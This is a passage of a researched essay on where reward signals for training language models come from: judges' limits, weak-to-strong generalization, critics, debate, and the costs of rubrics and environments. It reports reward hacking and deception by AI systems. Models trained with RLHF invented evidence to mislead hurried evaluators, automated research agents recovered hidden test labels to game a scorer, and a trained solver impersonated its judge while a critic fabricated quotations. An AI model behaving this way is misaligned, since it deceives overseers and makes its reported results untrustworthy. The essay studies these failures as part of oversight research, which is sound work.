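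In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the reward. The reward model never saw a reference answer. They evaluated the copies on MATH500, which has an answer key, and on the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judged the responses.

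| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields, answer key | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker produced 45% of the improvement that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. That is a lot for training that included no open-ended requests. But the untrained model hardly worked as an assistant, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer the question and stop. A model that already does this would have less to gain.

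Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many prompts from many fields, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Neither did changing the reward alone, because the reward model added little when all the prompts were mathematics. The model needed both open-ended requests and a reward that distinguished good responses from bad ones.

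The lead from chat training may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model and the judge could share biases that have little to do with quality. But on Arena-Hard, the lead remained after correcting for length and formatting, with a score of 77.0 compared with 62.8.

Chat training also raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did. A reward model for chat is unlikely to teach a model to solve competition problems, so this looks like another case of training bringing out existing skills. If so, some of the apparent transfer between fields comes from skills the model already had.

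### Uneven success in real research

Models in commercial use have had far more training of every kind, but their success still varies widely from task to task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August and mid-October the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing code to run and serve models. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

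The complaints about judgement fit the idea that skills transfer poorly from checkable work to other work, but the success rates fit it less well. Code that serves a model should be among the easier things to reward, because developers can test and time it, yet it has the lower success rate.

These figures can't isolate the effect of rewards, because the kinds of task differ in difficulty and in how much an agent has to know about OpenAI's systems. Researchers may also have changed what they delegated between March and October, as OpenAI cautions. To measure the effect of rewards, OpenAI would have to train versions of a model that differ only in their rewards and give them the same tasks, as Yin and colleagues did on a small scale.

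Their experiment also gives the best indication of when transfer is enough. Training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains on checkable benchmarks, while scores on open-ended requests kept rising as the researchers added more chat prompts. Models seem to pick up general habits, such as following the question and working through cases, quickly and from almost any reasonable training, so developers probably don't need a separate reward for these habits in every field. But a model can't learn from practice on equations which of two drugs works better, or what a particular client will find persuasive. For questions like these, transfer gives developers a better starting model, but they still have to find a reward.

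## Does a judge's competence limit what can be learned from that judge?

When no measurement, outcome or contest can supply a reward soon enough, developers have to use a judge's verdicts. A policy can learn from these verdicts, but it is less obvious whether it can become better than its judge. Silver and Sutton's case against prejudgement depends on this question.

### Where learning from verdicts stops

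The idea that a judge sets a ceiling is easiest to defend in this form: training on a judge's verdicts stops improving true quality once the judge can't tell better from worse among the policy's own attempts. To see why, suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + η × (reward − average reward), where η is a small number. The average quality of the policy's answers then changes by:

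change in average quality = η × average of [(reward − average reward) × (quality − average quality)]

The average on the right is the covariance of reward and quality over the answers the policy currently gives. It is positive as long as better answers tend to get higher rewards. If it falls to zero, quality stops improving, and if it becomes negative, training makes the answers worse. In a real language model, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, but the same logic applies.

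The covariance can shrink as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge marks essays out of ten, accurately up to 7, but gives every better essay a 7 as well and adds half a point to long essays.

| Stage of training | True quality of four essays | Judge's marks | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 (long), 4, 6 (long), 7 | 3.5, 4, 6.5, 7 | +2.4 |
| Late | 7 (long), 8 (long), 9, 10 | 7.5, 7.5, 7, 7 | −0.25 |

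Early in training, the half point for length hardly matters. Later it is the only difference between the marks, so the two weaker essays score higher. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the weaker essays an advantage of +1 and the better ones −1. A fault too small for developers to notice when they first tested the judge can therefore end up determining the whole reward.

The limit on what an agent can learn from a judge doesn't depend on how well the judge can write. Most concertgoers can't play the violin, but they can easily tell a beginner from a professional. A violinist who practised for their applause could become far better than anyone in the audience before the listeners stopped hearing any improvement. Skill at a task doesn't guarantee good judgement of it either. A doctor with excellent results may still mark down every treatment plan that includes an unfamiliar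 drug.

### How a policy can pass its judge

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a judge could write a good answer to only one question in ten, but always recognises a good one. If the policy also succeeds on one attempt in ten, a group of sixteen attempts contains at least one good answer 81% of the time. GRPO makes such answers more likely, so the policy can soon write good answers more often than the judge could.

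Independent errors tend to cancel out. If nine judges each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 73% of the time. Training similarly averages over thousands of verdicts from a single judge, so random errors mostly just slow it down.

A policy can also combine the strengths of several judges. One reviewer of grant applications may be good at spotting weak statistics and another at spotting unrealistic budgets. If developers use the sum of the two reviewers' marks as the reward, the policy can learn to get both the statistics and the budget right, and may write an application that neither reviewer could have written alone.

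### Errors and blind spots that judges share

Averaging helps much less when the same things mislead every judge. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 60% of comparisons. On the other 40%, some attractive feature of the worse answer misleads most people, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. The table shows how often the majority is right.

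| Number of judges | Unrelated errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 73% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

With 101 judges, the majority is almost always right in the first kind of comparison and almost always wrong in the second, so the panel does no better than one judge.

Language models seem to share a weakness of this kind when they judge research plans. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions, left out the results, and asked twelve leading models whether the methods were sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated as weak. Majority voting makes such a bias worse. If nine judges each approve a weak proposal 74% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority approves it 94% of the time.

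A stricter prompt cut these false approvals to 20%, but the models then approved only 36% of the sound proposals. The difference between these rates is a reward gap of 0.16, whereas a perfect judge would have a gap of 1. Leniency alone would do little harm under GRPO, but a gap this small suggests that the models also have trouble distinguishing sound proposals from weak ones.

Combining judges also fails when an answer has a merit that none of them looks for. If neither grant reviewer knows that a certain control experiment would settle a long dispute, neither gives any marks for it. The policy then gets no reward for including the experiment, and may replace it with something that does earn marks. The same happens with merits that appear only in later results, because adding reviewers to the panel doesn't help it predict those results.

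### Convincing evaluators without being right

Even when an answer key exists, recognising a good answer can be hard for someone in a hurry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators had the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and earned more for correct verdicts.

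Direct human approval would have cost too much to use as the training reward, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For reading questions, the reward came from a model fitted either to people's verdicts on arguments for an answer or to their preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. After training, the model's true accuracy had barely changed, but people approved of its work more often.

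| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

With the specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the passage. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs.

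A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on how much of this effect ordinary training would cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only a short piece of it, and GPT-4o judged that over 85% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

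Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time showing the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

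Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the original study, or its experiments with the specific reward model and programming. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The original evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after training, so the finding that people in a hurry can be misled stands. But that study can't establish how often a normal training run would teach a model to mislead people.

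Both versions fit the claim that a judge's competence limits what can be learned from it. A reward model without access to the story can't check whether an answer is right, so it can only reward arguments that sound good. Once the reward model had the story, training on its scores raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The limit therefore depends on the judge's information and time as well as its ability, and developers can often provide more information and time.

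### Choosing between research proposals

Extra information is harder to give a judge who is assessing a research proposal, because nobody has done the work yet. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience.

At first, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals for a question agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some of the disagreements came from misreading a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that they held with strong confidence. A further filter kept only the clearest cases, pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often one proposal could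 appear. Researchers agreed on the remaining 92 pairs an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model on these 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

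One weakness that Baig and colleagues found matters especially for training. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but GRPO would need the judge to make this kind of comparison, because it compares answers to the same question.

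These results also limit the argument that recognising good work is easier than producing it. Opus 4.6 wrote proposals that researchers confidently scored at least two points apart, but the best models could barely distinguish the better proposals from the worse ones. Training a policy on such a judge's preferences would do little to make it write more of the proposals researchers liked.

The researchers may not have judged as well as they could have either. Readers of *TASTE* calculated that each proposal got only about ten minutes, including discussion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web. A model that disagrees with the researchers also isn't necessarily wrong. If the researchers' labels were right on 80% of the pairs, a perfect judge would score 80%, while a judge who copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Measuring agreement with experts can therefore show that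 a model is catching up with them, but not that it has surpassed them.

### Learning from a whole field's verdicts

Journals have made similar choices for decades, and their records combine far more opinions than any panel could. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four journal tiers had published a paper. The input was each paper's research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or authors' names. For management research, the training set had 4,479 examples and the test set had 120 newer papers.

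| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading models, on average | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of editors and editorial board members | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 59.2% |

The best trained model's score in the seven other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. A small model therefore learned to predict journals' decisions better than people who make such decisions for a living. The averaging argument explains this result. Individual reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance, but thousands of decisions can still contain a pattern that a model can learn.

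The comparison with the editors is less one-sided than it looks. Although 48 editors took part, each paper received only about three ratings, and a vote of three removes little noise. The editors also judged each paper without its methods or results, which they would normally see at a journal, and they hadn't just studied thousands of labelled examples.

More importantly, the right answers in this test are human decisions. If the leading journals undervalue a certain kind of research, a model scores higher by undervaluing it too. Gong and colleagues describe the tiers as a stand-in for quality. A policy rewarded by such a model could learn to propose ideas that appeal to editors more than any they would have come up with themselves, but where the whole field is mistaken, the reward would push the policy towards the same mistake.

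Citations reflect some evidence that emerges after publication, since researchers cite work partly because they have found it useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call them a "community verdict". They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper was cited much more than the other. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, and it did equally well on papers published after its training period.

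Tong and colleagues then used this judge as a reward. A second model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

An idea that beat five of seven rivals would earn a reward of 5/7, or 0.71. Evaluators preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's. The judge is based on citations received after publication, but a newly proposed idea has no citations yet, so its reward is a prediction based on how the idea sounds.

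Citations also measure popularity. In one of the examples, the judge correctly favoured a paper on optimisation over one on generating training data, partly because it considered the topic more enduring. A policy can exploit this by choosing fashionable topics, even if its ideas about them are ordinary. Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and that citation counts aren't available when reviewers decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, which tests whether models can predict how quickly papers collect citations, warns that this measure is probably flawed.

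Prestige can confound citation counts, making a routine paper from a famous laboratory look like a better idea than it was. But a journal's decision reflects only what reviewers recognised at the time, while citations accumulate afterwards and can reveal years later that the reviewers overlooked something useful. Both pool human judgement, but citations also reflect some of the consequences of the work.

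Neither record can reward an idea that the field never had. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark, has the same limitation. Models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, and the benchmark scores how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. A proposal better than anything published that year would score badly because it would match nothing. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches.

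### When results settle the matter

For some research, developers can use a measured result instead of the experts' opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design and interpret machine-learning experiments on eight problems, each with a measurable score. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same separate coding agent ran them for every model. The test measures how much experimental computing a model needs to reach a given score, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half as much counts as having twice the expert's taste.

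The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) than the best of at least two human experts on each problem. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. The test could detect this lead because nobody had to recognise in advance that the model's experiments were better.

That doesn't contradict the poor scores on *TASTE*, which tested other models and a different skill. Sherburn also counts choosing an interesting problem as part of research taste, but *TasteVal* doesn't test that, because people chose all eight problems before the models began.

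## Can weak judges be helped to train stronger systems?

Few research proposals can be tested as cheaply as a machine-learning experiment, so for most of them developers still need a judge. If the judge is too weak, there are three main ways to get a better reward out of it:

- The judge labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model's verdicts then serve as the reward. Developers hope it will learn what the judge was aiming at without copying the judge's mistakes.
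- An assistant points out flaws in an answer, or splits it into parts that are easier to check. The reward is the judge's verdict after this help.
- Two models argue opposite sides, and the judge rewards the one that argues better.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began this line of work at OpenAI. They used a small model as a stand-in for human judges and a large one as a stand-in for future systems. The small model learned a task from correct answers and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. The large model trained on those labels. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

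performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak judge) / (perfect supervision − weak judge)

Suppose the weak judge scores 60, and the strong model scores 75 after training on the judge's labels but would score 80 if trained on correct ones. The strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the judge's score and 80, or 0.75 of the gap. A result of 0 means the strong model is no better than the judge, and 1 means the judge's labels worked as well as correct ones.

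On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a teacher roughly as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about such tasks from its general training, so it needed the labels mainly to identify which task was wanted. But a model that trains on enough labels will also learn the teacher's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once.

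Also training the student on its own confident predictions reduced the problem. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like the confidence rewards described earlier, this method should help only where the student's predictions are mostly right.

Results were much worse on the task closest to supplying a reward, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Evidence is mixed on whether students recover less when they are much stronger than their teachers. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that recovery fell steadily as the teacher got weaker relative to the student. Burns and colleagues found that, with the same teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap on chess puzzles but more of it on language tasks.

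### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported using AI agents to search for better training methods of this kind. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters, as the student. The main task was again to pick the better of two chat answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a server scored each submission. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

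One of the simpler methods they found shows how a student can overrule its teacher. Suppose the strong model, before any training, gives answer A a 20% chance of being better than answer B. The teacher, which is right 70% of the time, picks A. Combining the two opinions gives:

chance that A is better = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 37%

The student therefore trains on B as the more likely answer, despite the teacher's label. The full method also estimates how the teacher's reliability varies between examples, and it recovered 0.78 of the gap.

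The agents also found many ways to cheat:

- On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher.
- On a programming task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, or grouped them by the model that had probably written them.
- They trained copies from many random starting points and kept whichever the server scored highest.
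- They recovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

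Even so, the agents could test as many ideas as they liked against the same scores, which probably makes 0.97 somewhat too high. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematics and 0.47 in judging code. The other method tested recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made code judgements worse.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. According to the technical account, this was the method that had scored 0.78 by combining the two models' opinions, so the failure shows little about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic nevertheless calls the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The researchers suspect that their simple way of asking Sonnet 4's base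 model for its preferences gave answers too weak to correct the labels.

The task measured how well a student could predict choices that people had already made between chat answers. Because those choices were on record, the server could score any idea immediately, and the agents could learn from hundreds of failures. Their research problem was therefore in a verifiable domain. A developer who has only a weak judge can't calculate the performance gap recovered, because that requires the correct labels.

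### Pointing out flaws and splitting the work

People who overlook a flaw may still recognise it when a critic points it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI models to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

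Splitting the work may help a judge who can't assess an answer as a whole. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an early proposal, iterated amplification, in which the training signal for a hard question comes from combining answers to easier ones. The parts have to be separately checkable, and the checks have to be very reliable. If an argument has ten steps and a judge is right about each one 95% of the time, the judge gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Some faults also involve several parts, as when a business plan's price and sales forecast are each reasonable alone but incompatible.

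Factual claims are easier to separate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence and gives a verdict on each claim. On 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure, people judged 69.3% correctly by themselves and 73.3% when they saw the search results and quotations. Showing them the claims, reasoning and verdicts as well gave no significant gain, because people also followed the assistant's mistakes. The assistant therefore helped by finding evidence, and the experiment doesn't show that splitting the sentences helped people judge.

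The best arrangement used the assistant's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people who saw the evidence when it wasn't. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But once people had more practice, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

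A weak model can also criticise a stronger one. In Jin, Li and colleagues' *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a small model commented on a larger model's answers and the larger one revised them. The researchers then trained the larger model to answer as if it had already read the comments. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7, and with a different pair of models, the score on science questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7. These are the best scores during training, and the science score had fallen back to 39.3 by the end. More importantly, the researchers kept only comments that led to answers they knew were correct, so part of the supervision came from an answer key.

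### Two sides before a judge

A critic's invented bug can mislead a judge just as a bad answer can, so another model may be needed to reply to the critic. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models on such debates in 2018. Suppose a model claims that 1,024 invoices add up to €3 million, and its opponent disagrees. In each round, the first model gives a total for each half of the disputed invoices, and the opponent picks the half it disputes. After ten rounds they disagree about one invoice, which the judge can look up.

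With enough rounds of debate, a judge with limited abilities could in principle check answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too hard for the judge to solve. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that studies of oversight need to make learning central, because a winning argument is useful in training only if a model can learn to find it.

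Most disputes don't divide neatly into separate items that a judge can check, so debate depends on honest arguments being easier to defend than dishonest ones. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that they are. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and a program verified the debaters' quotations. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training them to persuade without an opponent did not.

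Part of this success comes from debaters having information the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. Debate always beat a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

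*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied people's mistaken beliefs about technology, for example about whether supersonic airliners ever flew. The table compares its findings with the earlier results on hidden stories.

| Study | Judge | Help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Debate | 60% | 88% |
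| | People | One adviser | 60% | 78% |
| | Language model | Debate | 48% | 76% |
| | Language model | One adviser | 48% | 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| | People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate corrected some of the mistaken beliefs, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. More worryingly, when panels of similar model judges discussed their verdicts, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, although this reversed in diverse panels.

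In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. The judge could see the programming and logic problems in full, and the critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, raising a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

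Neither was true of the two pairs that didn't benefit. In one of them, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability.

Where debate helped, it reduced wrong passes, the more damaging errors on hard tasks, by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing.

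### Training against a critic

Better labels don't guarantee better training, because the models can learn to exploit the judge. In the strongest test so far, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning with a model judge (RLAIF) to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite. The same policy learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. If six of the judge's eight votes accepted a solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

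| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact checker | 77.3% |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the exact checker. Both policies surpassed their judge, Flash Lite, which solves only 66.7% of these problems itself. When the gap is measured from Flash Lite's own score, as in the original definition, the judge alone recovered about 56% of it and the judge with a critic about 76%.

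The critic helped more later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and eventually did this in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain when developers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited the length of critiques. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it received more reward when the solver received less. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

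Two other results count against the assumptions behind these methods. Having the solver divide its work into short numbered steps gave worse results than using the judge alone. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict learned only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to make it persuasive. Kenton and colleagues tested these methods only in mathematics, and sound arguments may be even harder to distinguish from persuasive ones in other domains.

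### What arguments can't reveal

These methods can help a judge who hasn't seen a relevant passage, has missed a bug or a skipped step, or has made labelling mistakes that a stronger model can correct. In each case, a document or one of the models already contains what the judge lacks. The evidence comes mostly from tasks with answer keys, but the same help could plausibly work elsewhere. For example, a critic might point out that a treatment plan ignores a patient's kidney disease, and a doctor could confirm this from the records.

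The methods don't help when everyone involved shares a mistake. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that drug A works better than drug B, and a strong model has learned the same belief from medical texts. The model gives A a 90% chance of being better, and a teacher it treats as 70% reliable also picks A. The formula that let the student overrule its teacher now makes the model 95% sure of A. A debater arguing for B would have no good evidence to offer, because nobody has compared the drugs. Doctors would discover the mistake only after patients had taken both drugs.

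## How much human work do these rewards still need?

Critics and debates can improve a judge's verdicts, but someone still has to supply the questions, rubrics and practice environments. Even when these are good, there may not be enough of them, because rubrics are of little use once the policy satisfies them all.

Every source of reward needs some human work. The main difference is how many attempts developers can score with each piece of it.

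| Source of reward | What people supply | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers (for comparison; the policy imitates them) | A complete answer to each question | One example per answer |
| Reward models | Comparisons between answers | Millions of attempts, until the policy learns to exploit the model |
| Rubrics and reference answers | Criteria or a good answer for each question | Every attempt at that question |
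| Measured environments | The environment, its tasks and a check for each task | Every attempt; one website can hold hundreds of tasks |
| Users' reactions | Ordinary use of a product, and rules for turning behaviour into a score | One attempt per reaction, or far more through a reward model |
| Forecasts | News, and rules for choosing questions | Every forecast of the same event |
| Logged data | Past decisions and results, and knowledge of what might confound them | Any policy that stays close to past decisions |
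| Contests between agents | Rules and payoffs | Unlimited games |
| The model's own signals | Questions, and sometimes reference answers | Unlimited attempts, but training often collapses |

### Writing an answer or writing a rubric

A lawyer can help train a model by writing a good answer to a legal question, or by listing what a good answer should contain. The written answer gives the model one example to imitate, whereas developers can use the list to score every attempt at the question. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by Mechanize, which sells training tasks, assumes 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs, or 320 in total.

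Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers who do this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If a lawyer spends an hour on a rubric that scores 320 attempts, the lawyer's time costs $1.25 per attempt. If the lawyer instead spent six minutes reading each attempt, it would cost $40 per attempt, or $12,800 in total. After fifty runs, the same rubric would have scored 3,200 attempts.

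A reward model needs less human work per question because the same model can score answers to many questions. Meta's model for predicting heart reactions scored answers to about a million prompts in each of two training runs.

HealthBench shows how much work a large set of expert rubrics takes. *Health-SCORE* reports that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months. They came from 60 countries and had 26 types of medical training, according to *TheraAgent* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. That averages about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician.

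*Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the conversations with guidance from physicians. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote criteria for each one. Several physicians also approved 34 shared criteria for critical behaviour, such as sending someone to emergency care.

Training on all 5,000 conversations, with sixteen answers to each and eleven criteria per answer, would take 880,000 verdicts per pass. The 60,896 physician verdicts that OpenAI used to test its model judge are about 7% of that. Physicians could write the rubrics, but they couldn't realistically have graded all the answers too.

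Other people can also reuse the rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) submitted HealthBench questions to Google and had GPT-4.1 grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries at the top of the search results. GPT-4.1 made 41,180 verdicts using criteria the physicians had already written.

### What laboratories pay

Mercor, which supplies professionals to write and grade training material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays this figure from The Information and adds that about 91% came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million. Even at $400 an hour, that would pay for about a million hours of work in six months. The total includes testing models as well as training them.

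Environments are another large expense. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Simpler copies of websites often cost about $20,000, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A laboratory buys each copy once and can reuse it for later models.

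In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

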